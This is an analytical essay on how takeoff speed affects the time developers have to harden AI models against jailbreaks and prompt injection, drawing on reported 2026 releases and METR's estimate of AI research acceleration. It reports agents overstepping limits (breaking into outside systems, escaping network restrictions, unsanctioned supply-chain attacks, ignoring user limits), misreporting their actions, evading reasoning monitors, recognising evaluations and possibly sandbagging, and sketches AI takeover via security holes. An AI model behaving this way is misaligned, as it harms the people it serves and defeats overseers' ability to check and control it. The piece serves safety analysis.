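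A slow takeoff probably also lets more companies catch up with the leaders, which gives attackers more models to choose from. Defenders learn during these years too, and Schneier expects any solution to involve using AI for defense. Whether defenders benefit more than attackers from the extra time depends on whether what they learn stays useful for as long. Fixes for particular jailbreaks probably don't, since each fix stops one trick and an attacker needs only one that still works, but spending limits and other controls outside the model probably do.

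### Holes that aren't worth exploiting

Another comment under *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* gives a less obvious reason to worry about slow takeoffs. The commenter imagines a world that automates more and more of its work using AI systems with vulnerable parts. Some weaknesses are in the models, and others come from badly designed software, ordinary bugs and the people who work with the systems. Banks, intelligence services and aircraft may be fairly secure, while other parts of the economy have obvious vulnerabilities.

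The commenter points out that even if people fixed every hole that somebody was able to exploit, the holes that only a more capable attacker could use would stay open. The commenter also calls that assumption too optimistic. In practice, people leave a hole open if many attackers could exploit it but have better uses for their time, and they don't fix holes they don't know about or ones that attackers exploit without anyone noticing.

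A low rate of attacks doesn't show that systems are secure, because most attacks may just not be worth carrying out yet. Many vulnerabilities could become worth exploiting at the same time if the stakes rise, attackers' abilities suddenly improve, or someone finds a way to profit from exploiting many of them together.

An invented example shows how takeoff speed affects security. A shop's AI systems have 100 security holes, each worth £1,000 to an attacker. The costs of exploiting them are spread evenly from almost nothing to £10,000. Attackers therefore exploit only the 10 that cost less than £1,000, and the shop fixes those. Over the takeoff, better AI cuts attackers' costs to an eighth. Holes that would have cost up to £8,000 to exploit now cost less than £1,000, so another 70 become profitable. The shop fixes holes only after they become profitable to exploit, and it can fix two a month.

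| What happens (all numbers invented) | Holes that become profitable | Fixed during takeoff | Profitable and still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36-month takeoff | 70 | About 54 | About 16 |
| 9-month takeoff | 70 | 18 | 52 |
| Years of slow progress, then a 9-month takeoff | 140 | 18 | 122 |

In the 36-month takeoff, attackers' costs halve every year. The shop nearly keeps up until the last year, when 40 of the 70 security holes become profitable to exploit. In a nine-month takeoff, it falls much further behind.

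In the last and worst case, the shop spends several years installing more AI while attackers' costs hardly change, and the number of holes doubles to 200. Few of the new ones are worth exploiting, so nothing seems wrong. When the fast takeoff comes, 140 holes become profitable to exploit within nine months. Even if AI let the shop fix 16 a month instead of two, about 30 would still be open at the end, because most of the 140 become profitable in the last three months.

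The commenter describes this world as approximately a fast takeoff in the middle of a slow one. Some forecasts are roughly similar. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, written by researchers who disagree about the pace of AI, those who expect radical change within a decade predict continuous progress that accelerates rapidly once AI automates AI research.

The argument is much weaker if people fix holes before attackers have a reason to use them. Companies did this when they used Claude Mythos Preview to scan their own software. The shop could do the same by fixing the next-cheapest holes during the quiet years. At two a month, it would close all 140 in less than six years. But it would have to know where the holes were and pay for repairs that seemed unnecessary.

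The commenter lists five ways in which such holes could lead to serious harm:

- Someone exploits a weakness inside an AI company, and a method of training safe AI fails as a result.
- A misaligned AI that could otherwise have done only limited damage uses the holes to take control.
- People exploit the holes routinely, in ways that nobody detects or has a reason to stop, and destroy much of the value AI creates.
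- Criminals or terrorists use the holes to cause damage.
- Countries use them against each other in a war between great powers.

FAR.AI forecasts whether researchers will solve robustness before or after transformative AI. The commenter doubts that transformative AI is the right dividing line. For the first two dangers, the relevant date is when an AI first becomes able to take control from everyone else. That might happen when AI has automated a quarter of economically relevant tasks, half a year after it has automated all of them, or never. The other three dangers may grow gradually, with no single date by which robustness must be solved.

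A comment in the same discussion distinguishes systems that cannot be exploited from systems that nobody will exploit. A shop that nobody tries to rob has the second kind of security. That security lasts only as long as attackers' abilities and incentives stay the same, and a takeoff changes both.

### Gradual danger and clear thresholds

People may check for danger more carefully when they are about to do something dramatic. Before the first nuclear test, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Before CERN started its large particle collider, scientists studied whether it could destroy the Earth. In each case, the people responsible had a single event to approve, and they took a strange-sounding fear seriously.

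In a slow takeoff, each new model may be only a little more capable than the last, which turned out fine, so its developer may see little need for a special review. Small risks can still add up to one that would alarm almost everyone if it came from a single step. If a developer takes 20 steps, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of disaster, the total chance of disaster is about 33 per cent.

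People also get used to failures. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* recounts how an untested update led Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to post hateful and abusive messages for hours. The company took it down briefly, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions afterward. The failure seems to have changed users' behavior very little, even though visible failures of weak systems are supposed to be one of the main benefits of a slow takeoff.

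The nuclear test and the collider are weak evidence because both reviews concluded that the danger wasn't real, so nobody knows whether the projects would have stopped if the answer had been less clear. A fast takeoff may not have a clear threshold either, because developers might recognise its start only in hindsight. Small steps also make it easier for engineers to predict how a system will behave, because it differs only slightly from one they have tested. A slow takeoff therefore makes careful checking easier but gives people less reason to do it. Regulators could supply the missing thresholds by requiring a full review whenever a model passed a set level of ability, even if it didn't seem like a big step.

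### Whether adoption is slow whatever laboratories achieve

So far, a slow takeoff has meant both that AI improves slowly and that people have years to use each version, but one can happen without the other. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think adoption will be slow even if capabilities grow quickly. In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades".

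Narayanan and Kapoor describe four stages between an invention and its effects in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). Researchers develop a capability, companies build products around it, users learn to work with those products, and organisations and laws adapt. Better models mainly speed up the beginning of this process. Later stages can remain slow. American air traffic control, for example, still depends on technology from the mid-20th century, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when laboratories develop it, so society has many chances to control them.

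The AI Futures Project replies that the most aggressive adopters determine the pace of adoption. A hospital may spend years approving an official system for predicting sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection, while its doctors ask ChatGPT about their patients. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. People can adopt a language model without their employer's permission because it works a little like a human assistant and needs almost no installation.

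Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, see little evidence of rapid diffusion. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors used AI, but many used it for tasks such as transcribing notes. About 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11 per cent the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject ChatGPT's first 100 million users in two months as evidence of rapid diffusion, because those were curious early users and the number had apparently only doubled a year later. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of users used them on any given day.

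All these figures are from 2025 or earlier, and the two sides are partly measuring different things. For security, the number of users matters less than what they allow AI to do. An attacker can gain much more from an agent that can order drugs than from a program that only transcribes a doctor's notes, even if only a few hospitals use the agent.

Slow adoption can also end abruptly. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that use of thinking models rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches to them automatically. They also point out that new AI capabilities now reach everyone at once. In the 1990s, high prices and slow connections gave people years of practice with the internet before they relied on it. That delay, which protected users from having to decide quickly, has largely disappeared.

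The blogger oliviahelens accepts in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. A takeoff that starts gradually could still finish fast, so the pace of past adoption is better evidence about how long developers have to secure today's chatbots than about how long they will have near the end of a takeoff.

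### Four combinations of capability and adoption

Another example with invented numbers shows how capability growth and adoption combine. Five generations of AI arrive at equal intervals over either 36 months or 9 months. Developers test each generation until the next is ready, either 7.2 or 1.8 months later, and then release it. It comes into wide use either two weeks or two years after release.

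| Capability growth | Adoption | Hardening window for each generation | Who is most exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slow | 31.2 months | A few early adopters |
| Slow | Fast | 7.7 months | The public, for years |
| Fast | Slow | 25.8 months | Laboratories and the most aggressive adopters |
| Fast | Fast | 2.3 months | Almost everyone, at once |

If both are slow, developers have plenty of time, and early adopters discover many of the problems before most people depend on the system. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something close to this. The main weakness of this scenario is that attackers have little to gain from a system with few users, so some holes will be found only when wide use makes them profitable to exploit.

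The four premises are most likely to hold when capability grows slowly but adoption is fast. Millions of customers run into problems and complain, and 7.7 months is enough time for the 2.8-month repeat rounds in the earlier time-needed example. It isn't enough for the original 11 months of hardening, so developers would need to have started before the takeoff. The public is exposed to vulnerable systems while developers learn, and the shop could also collect the most unexploited holes in this case.

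The table's figure of 25.8 months makes fast capability growth with slow adoption look safer than it is. The takeoff ends after nine months, well over a year before the first generation reaches wide use. By then, its developer may have finished hardening it, but there may be no demand left for it. Organisations that adopt AI early, perhaps including armies and government offices, will probably want the newest model, which has had the least testing.

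If both are fast, 2.3 months is too short even for a repeat round. Everyone, including attackers, gets each new system on the same day, before developers have finished securing it. Limits outside the model, such as the £40 spending cap, would be among the few protections that could keep up.

Slow adoption helps mainly against prompt injection, because a seller can't trick an agent until a customer has given it money to spend. Jailbreaking a model requires only access to it, so attackers can start on the day of release even if most people wait two years to adopt it. Developers therefore have 7.2 or 1.8 months to prepare for jailbreaks, whatever the rate of adoption.

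### When the strongest systems stay inside laboratories

AI laboratories may be the fastest adopters of AI. The AI Futures Project argues that slow diffusion hardly applies to them, because they face little regulation, know how to use AI well and already use their latest models in their own work. In its scenario, this internal use drives recursive self-improvement. A laboratory could take AI far beyond human level while the public still used a much weaker product.

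The hardening window, or the time before wide deployment, would then be long, but the system's most important use would begin almost as soon as training ended. If the second of five generations helps design and test the third, a successful manipulation of the second could affect every later one. Thorough testing of the fifth before release might protect customers from jailbreaks but still miss a flaw introduced months earlier.

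Using a model only inside the laboratory keeps most attackers away. Strangers can't send it requests, and the laboratory can watch a few thousand employees more closely than a hundred million customers. But agents that do research read web pages and install other people's software, so outsiders can still reach them through hidden instructions. A dishonest employee could manipulate them directly, and so could other AI systems, including a new model that exploits the AI agents training it.

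In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, FAR.AI suggests several protections that a laboratory can use before release. It can keep a helper system that only performs checks separate from the main system, so that the main system isn't trained against it. It can use several helpers that work in different ways, so that fooling one doesn't fool them all. It can also periodically return the main system to an earlier saved version and repeat the training with an improved helper, which then only has to avoid being fooled by the same trick twice. But repeating the training takes time and computing power, which a laboratory would be reluctant to give up in a fast takeoff.

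Narayanan and Kapoor would probably dispute how far internal use could take a laboratory. They don't expect recursive self-improvement to produce superintelligence, because better technical design can't remove the outside obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems. They concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves it. Their view that risks arise at deployment can also apply to internal use, because a laboratory that lets AI agents write code and run experiments has already deployed them, before the public has seen them.

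If a laboratory kept its strongest systems for internal use, it would also lose much of the security benefit of a slow takeoff, because customers couldn't report problems with those systems and outside researchers couldn't publish attacks on them. The laboratory would have to look for weaknesses itself or invite others in to do it, and a security review would be most useful before a model was first used internally.

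## What developers did with the time before release in 2026

A developer can gain more time to harden a model by delaying its release. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI restricted, delayed or paused work on several of their most capable models, and OpenAI cancelled the public release of one. These cases are the most direct evidence so far on whether the pace of AI or companies' own choices determine how much time there is. They also show that companies often use the extra time for something other than making the model harder to manipulate.

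### Claude Mythos Preview and managed access

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to fix their own software. The partners included Apple, the security company CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation.

This work made other software more secure, but not the model itself. When Apple fixes a bug that Mythos found, phones become safer, but Mythos is as easy to jailbreak as before. Restricting access stops most people from trying to jailbreak it and gives Anthropic more time to improve the model's defenses. However, the public can start attacking the model as soon as the restriction ends.

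Policy researchers call this approach managed access. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) argue in *Beyond Glasswing* that it is useful because AI finds vulnerabilities faster than people can repair them. Engineers have to test every repair because a faulty update can itself do great damage, as a CrowdStrike update did to airports in 2024. Managed access gives defenders a head start on this work, much like Toner's adaptation buffer.

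Managed access also has drawbacks. It delays useful products, and it makes developers' claims harder to check, including Anthropic's claims about Mythos. It leaves most organisations without the best AI. Anthropic's first partners were mostly large American companies, although some of the systems the internet depends on are in other countries.

Ee and Kraprayoon worry more that defenders will waste the head start. A hospital or water company may have nobody who can use a model like Mythos, and security vendors have little reason to build products for them. Ee and Kraprayoon compare this to China's Covid policy, which kept the virus under control for two years but ended in a wave of deaths because too few elderly people were vaccinated. They want governments to decide which defenders need help first, pay for tools those defenders can use, and send engineers to install them.

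The head start was also short. OpenAI published its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) on 23 April, at most 22 days after Glasswing began. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 per cent of UK AISI's expert-level hacking tasks and Mythos Preview passed 68.6 per cent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI's specialists jailbroke GPT-5.5 in about six hours, so Anthropic's restriction may have delayed a skilled attacker by only a few weeks.

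One company can't extend the head start for long if its rivals release similar models. Even an agreement among the leading companies would extend it only until open models caught up. UK AISI found that open models took 6 to 10 months to catch up in hacking skills through most of 2025, but only 4 to 7 months by July 2026.

OpenAI chose a broader form of managed access than Anthropic, with several tiers of vetted users. This reaches more defenders but relies more on the vetting. By September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all reserving their most capable hacking tools for approved users, according to Futurum's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. In November, OpenAI also restricted a specialised model called GPT-6 Cyber to approved users. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that researchers used it to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and that its maker,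 Mozilla, began releasing repairs. This is a good result for managed access, although Mozilla, unlike a small hospital, has its own engineers to make the repairs.

### The summer's pauses

At the US government's request, OpenAI first gave its next major release, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners and continued testing it. OpenAI released the model broadly on 9 July, the date of its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

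Later that month, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing, and OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. Anthropic's models had also reached real organisations during tests. Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training for several weeks, according to its August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. UK AISI had a similar incident in an exercise that compared seven models over 122 runs.

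Companies used these pauses mainly to contain AI systems rather than to make them hard to manipulate. OpenAI improved its monitoring and the isolation and network controls of its training computers. Containment also gives some protection against manipulation, because an agent that can't reach the internet can't read instructions that a stranger has hidden there. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it now thinks frontier training should take place without live internet access. It also tests the isolation by having teams of its strongest models try to break out.

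### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in a forthcoming model, Astra. Critical is the top level in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide what safeguards a model needs. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human help. OpenAI said it was pausing internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements.

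On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. It began releasing the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement, but gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking functions.

The hardening window was longer than those 27 days, since OpenAI must have been able to test Astra before it announced the results. Nobody outside the company knows when it would otherwise have released the model, so the 27 days aren't a precise measure of the delay. OpenAI says only that it delayed parts of Astra's development and release over "several weeks". It also held back a large training run for future versions of Astra until 28 August, which didn't give testers more time with Astra itself but may have delayed the next model.

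Some of the work before release made Astra harder to manipulate. OpenAI's training raised its refusal rate for hacking jailbreaks and taught it to refuse a wider range of requests from users whose accounts looked risky. Astra did better than earlier models against both the fixed set of jailbreaks described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and automated attackers that could change their approach in response to its answers. Half the prompts in the fixed set came from an attacking model that had supplied no training data.

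The same document compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of the previous model. The security company Gray Swan ran the prompt injection test, and OpenAI ran the others. Lower figures are better.

| What the test measured | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection succeeded at least once in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Agent followed improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
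| Agent tried to get around a warning or restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Agent attacked planted targets outside its task | 55.4% | 0% |

The message board test is especially relevant to AI systems that manipulate other AI systems. An agent was given a browsing task without an internet connection, but it could read a simulated board where messages encouraged it to reveal private information or approve unauthorised access. OpenAI kept revising the test to make models misbehave, so Sol's 52 per cent isn't an estimate of how often this would happen in ordinary use. Astra engaged with the board in 27 per cent of runs but never followed the improper instructions.

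Astra did much worse in a different test by UK AISI, which reported on 28 September that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its victim through software that the victim relies on. The Next Web reported that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's separate hacking filters turned off, so the figures don't show how often the public version would do this.

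Sol had behaved much worse than Astra in OpenAI's test with planted targets, but Astra behaved worse in AISI's simulation. Both results can be right, because an agent might leave alone the two planted targets in OpenAI's unusually difficult hacking challenges but overstep its instructions in another setting. On 9 September, OpenAI had added a warning to its results, saying that an absence of failures in testing doesn't establish that a model is reliable.

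AISI's finding is about misalignment, since no outsider had tricked the model into attacking. But it also matters for hardening, because it shows that a developer's tests can miss a problem that outside testers find. AISI published the result 25 days after the release began, nearly as long as the time between OpenAI's first announcement and the release. OpenAI may have learned of it sooner, but organisations deciding in those first weeks whether to use Astra couldn't take it into account.

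### GPT-6.1 Astra and the September pause

OpenAI planned to release an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but cancelled the public release in late September because of its own test results. The model was better at finishing difficult tasks but worse at staying within the limits that users set, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. It sometimes continued without asking permission or used outside services when this could be unsafe. It was also less reliable at telling users what it had done.

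Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope and "avoiding laziness", in a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. An agent that gives up at the first obstacle is safe but not very useful. Training it to persist may also teach it to ignore obstacles people put there on purpose. A persistent agent buying the customer's kettle might find a shop that delivers sooner, or it might look for a way around her £40 limit.

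The cancellation shows that a company can hold back a finished model shortly before its planned launch. It is weaker evidence that companies will wait for a model to become hard to manipulate, because the reported problems arose without any attacker. OpenAI said it would look for the cause and continue to refine the underlying model.

OpenAI had meanwhile paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in the company's network restrictions. At least part of that work had restarted by mid-November, when employees were using new models internally and the company released them to the public. It is less clear when the pause ended or whether every training run had resumed. On 18 November, OpenAI listed pausing internal training among the ways it was pacing development. It also said its new requirements, such as written safety cases explaining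 why a model is safe enough to use, slowed its releases.

### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, alongside a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November, about seven weeks after the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Both models were available in ChatGPT by the next day.

GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to the public with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement, meaning it can contribute substantially to building better AI. *2027*, by therandomarchivist, reports that in one test it cut the time needed to train a small language model by an average of 42.87 per cent, compared with 14.59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI rates both models Critical for hacking.

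In the first tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol were easier to jailbreak than GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator thezvi credits OpenAI with reporting the problem plainly but thinks the adjustment only partly solved it.

The default limits on hacking help are also stricter than before. OpenAI acknowledges that they block some legitimate security research and make the models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted hacking work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). A developer with little time can make a model refuse more requests, but this doesn't necessarily make it better at distinguishing honest users from attackers.

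The damage a successful jailbreak could cause had grown. OpenAI tested its models on recently disclosed flaws in Google's Chrome browser and V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choosing in 53.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. In a separate test by the security company Irregular, GPT-6.2 Astra still couldn't break into any fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved.

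OpenAI made much more progress against another kind of manipulation, in which attackers get a model to reveal its private reasoning, which they can use to train a copy with many of the same abilities but none of the safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports an internal test using automated attackers that adapted to the defenses. They succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, but only 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones.

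If outside tests confirm that result, developers can remove most of a weakness within about two and a half months, the time between the two releases. The same model became easier to jailbreak in other ways during those months. This fits UK AISI's view that robustness depends mainly on how much effort a company puts into its defenses. It also means a single figure for "robustness" can hide large changes in opposite directions.

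Testing may be getting less reliable. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Based on mixed results, thezvi suspects that it also held back on some biology tests. A model that behaves differently in tests would be difficult to make secure even with plenty of time.

Such errors are more serious given the model's self-improvement rating. OpenAI warns that a model helping with research could alter test results, produce bad training data or add vulnerabilities to research software. If reviewers missed the change, it could weaken the safety of later models. Before letting more employees use GPT-6.2 Astra for programming, OpenAI studied the model's behavior, further isolated its own research systems and built Control Room, a central system that can monitor and stop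 the model's work.

In December, UK AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network, on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had spent five months building the network, which it intended as its hardest hacking test, and had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed. The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, while a typical one took about 15 hours and cost $168.

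AISI tested the model without the public version's safeguards, so the result shows what an attacker might gain by getting past them. GPT-6 Astra had also succeeded in every run it finished, but GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. OpenAI released the two models 56 days apart. AISI needed nearly three times as long to build the test, which suggests that outside testers could struggle to keep up even at the pace of 2026.

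### Choice and competition

OpenAI's behavior in 2026 is good evidence that developers can lengthen the time before release when they want to. The company paused work on Astra under its own policy and cancelled a launch because of its own tests, and neither step required a slower takeoff. The preview of GPT-5.6 shows that a government can also get a company to wait, at least briefly, by asking.

But the delays were short. OpenAI's training pause in the summer lasted two weeks, and Astra's release began less than four weeks after the warning about its hacking ability. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, customers waited at most about seven weeks past the planned date for a new flagship. The main releases from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra came 77, 56 and 75 days apart, an average of about 2.3 months. In the earlier invented example, repeating the hardening for a new generation took 2.8 months.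 Real hardening may take more or less time, but releases this frequent leave little time for delays in hardening.

Competition probably explains part of this. In December 2025, OpenAI sped up the release of GPT-5.2 after an internal "code red" over Google's Gemini 3, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI fast-tracks GPT-5.2 launch after internal ‘code red’*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that Gemini 3 had affected the company's results less than he had feared.

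Competitive pressure to release models quickly continued in 2026. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, it charged developers 20 per cent less than for GPT-6 Astra and advertised better results than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on several tests (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). A company competing on price and performance loses customers if it waits much longer than its rivals to release a model.

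This is only circumstantial evidence of why the 2026 delays ended. OpenAI may have ended them because it thought the work was done. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it said the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. To tell the two explanations apart, outsiders would need to know which problems remained open at each release and whether more time would have fixed them.

Companies restricted particular functions for much longer than they delayed whole models. Anthropic was still limiting Mythos to approved organisations in late September, more than five months after Glasswing began. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broadly but kept their most permissive hacking settings for vetted users. Restricting only some functions makes commercial sense, because most customers never need a model to attack a browser. It also gives defenders some of the benefit of a longer delay.

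Such restrictions work less well against prompt injection. A developer can reserve hacking tools for a few hundred specialists, but millions of customers want an agent that reads web pages and buys things, and a dishonest seller can exploit those abilities. To gain more time to secure these agents, a company would have to delay or limit a product it wants to sell to almost everyone.

A faster takeoff would let rivals gain more ground during each week that a developer delays release. By November, Anthropic's AI was improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, according to an estimate by the evaluation group METR that therandomarchivist cites. A rival improving at that rate would make as much progress during a 27-day delay as it once would have made in 51 days, while the company that waits would still get only 27 days of testing.

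## Which takeoff speeds the evidence supports

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's AI was improving about 1.9 times as fast as before. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. Their findings are the best evidence so far that AI already speeds up AI research a great deal, and have led several forecasters to expect superhuman AI researchers in 2027. But the findings don't directly show how long a takeoff would last, because that depends on whether progress keeps accelerating. Internal data from OpenAI and Google give some reason to doubt that it will.

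### Forecasts of dates

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in about 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. This date doesn't indicate takeoff speed. Development might take that long because one idea is missing, and everything else could move quickly once someone finds it.

Asking for a second date doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose three forecasters give these dates (all invented):

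| Forecaster | Human-level AI | Far superhuman AI | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2028 | 2029 | 1 year |
| B | 2040 | 2070 | 30 years |
| C | 2060 | 2061 | 1 year |
| Median | 2040 | 2061 | 1 year |

The two median dates are 21 years apart, although most of these forecasters expect a one-year takeoff. Researchers can measure expected takeoff speed from a survey only if they calculate the gap between each person's two dates before taking the median.

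Forecasters also have a poor record on dates. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) argues against a fast takeoff but acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. The pace of AI research and the factors that might limit it are better evidence about takeoff speed.

### When the feedback loop accelerates

The feedback loop of recursive self-improvement starts as soon as AI helps with AI research at all, but progress accelerates only if each improvement speeds up research by more than it increases the work needed for the next one.

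A simple formula shows the condition. Suppose a laboratory's computing power stays the same, and measure progress in doublings of its AI's research ability. Then:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × d / L^w

- L is how many times as much research labour the laboratory has after a doubling, counting both people and AI.
- w, between 0 and 1, is how much research depends on labour, with the rest depending on computing power for experiments.
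- d is how many times as much research the next doubling takes, because the laboratory has already used the easier ideas.

The loop accelerates if:

L^w > d

For example, suppose the first doubling takes six months, each doubling triples research labour (L = 3), and each one takes 1.5 times as much research as the last (d = 1.5). If labour and experiments matter equally (w = 0.5), research becomes about 1.73 times as fast with each doubling. Research speed therefore grows more than the amount of research needed, so each doubling takes less time than the last. The second takes 5.2 months, and the first five take 23 months together.

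If research depends more on experiments (w = 0.3), it becomes only 1.39 times as fast with each doubling. The second doubling then takes 6.5 months, and the first five take 35 months in total. AI still helps a great deal, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

An accelerating loop doesn't guarantee a very short takeoff. The five doublings would have taken 30 months at a constant pace, so the acceleration saves only seven months. For all five to take less than a year, research would have to become about three times as fast with each doubling, which is twice the factor by which difficulty grows.

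The formula also shows why a single measurement of pace can't establish whether progress will keep accelerating. AI tools might double a laboratory's pace once without increasing it further. Takeoff would then take half as long as it would without the tools, but it wouldn't keep getting faster. Laboratories also keep buying chips, so their progress can continue even if the loop would slow down on its own.

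### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people's work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and headcount, and data on how much the company used AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

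METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

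The result depends a good deal on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

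METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs that it soon might.

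#### Evidence that Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers can see the growth in test scores but not why METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. This gap is serious because acceleration from hiring or better data wouldn't be evidence of a feedback loop.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing exactly what drives the acceleration would help other developers go faster and make the risks worse.

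Anthropic's agreement is only modest support, since the company was about to sell shares to the public and might benefit from a reputation for fast progress. But its own published account had been more cautious than METR's. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

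METR saw no major limits on algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the following 12 months. But its view of the possible limits changed several times during the work, so it isn't confident about this.

METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. Outsiders therefore know roughly how much faster the company's models are improving, but not whether its work on making them safe and hard to manipulate has grown in proportion.

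#### Earlier estimates

About six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic estimated in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 that progress was at least 1.5 times as fast as before, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It gave a figure of 1.7 in its documentation for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hadn't released.

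The figures 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 don't show a rising trend, because the first is a lower bound and the others use different sets of models. They do suggest that outsiders will notice an acceleration late. As thezvi notes, someone looking only at the public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Outside testers who wait for a release may lose some of the time for hardening before they learn that a takeoff has started.

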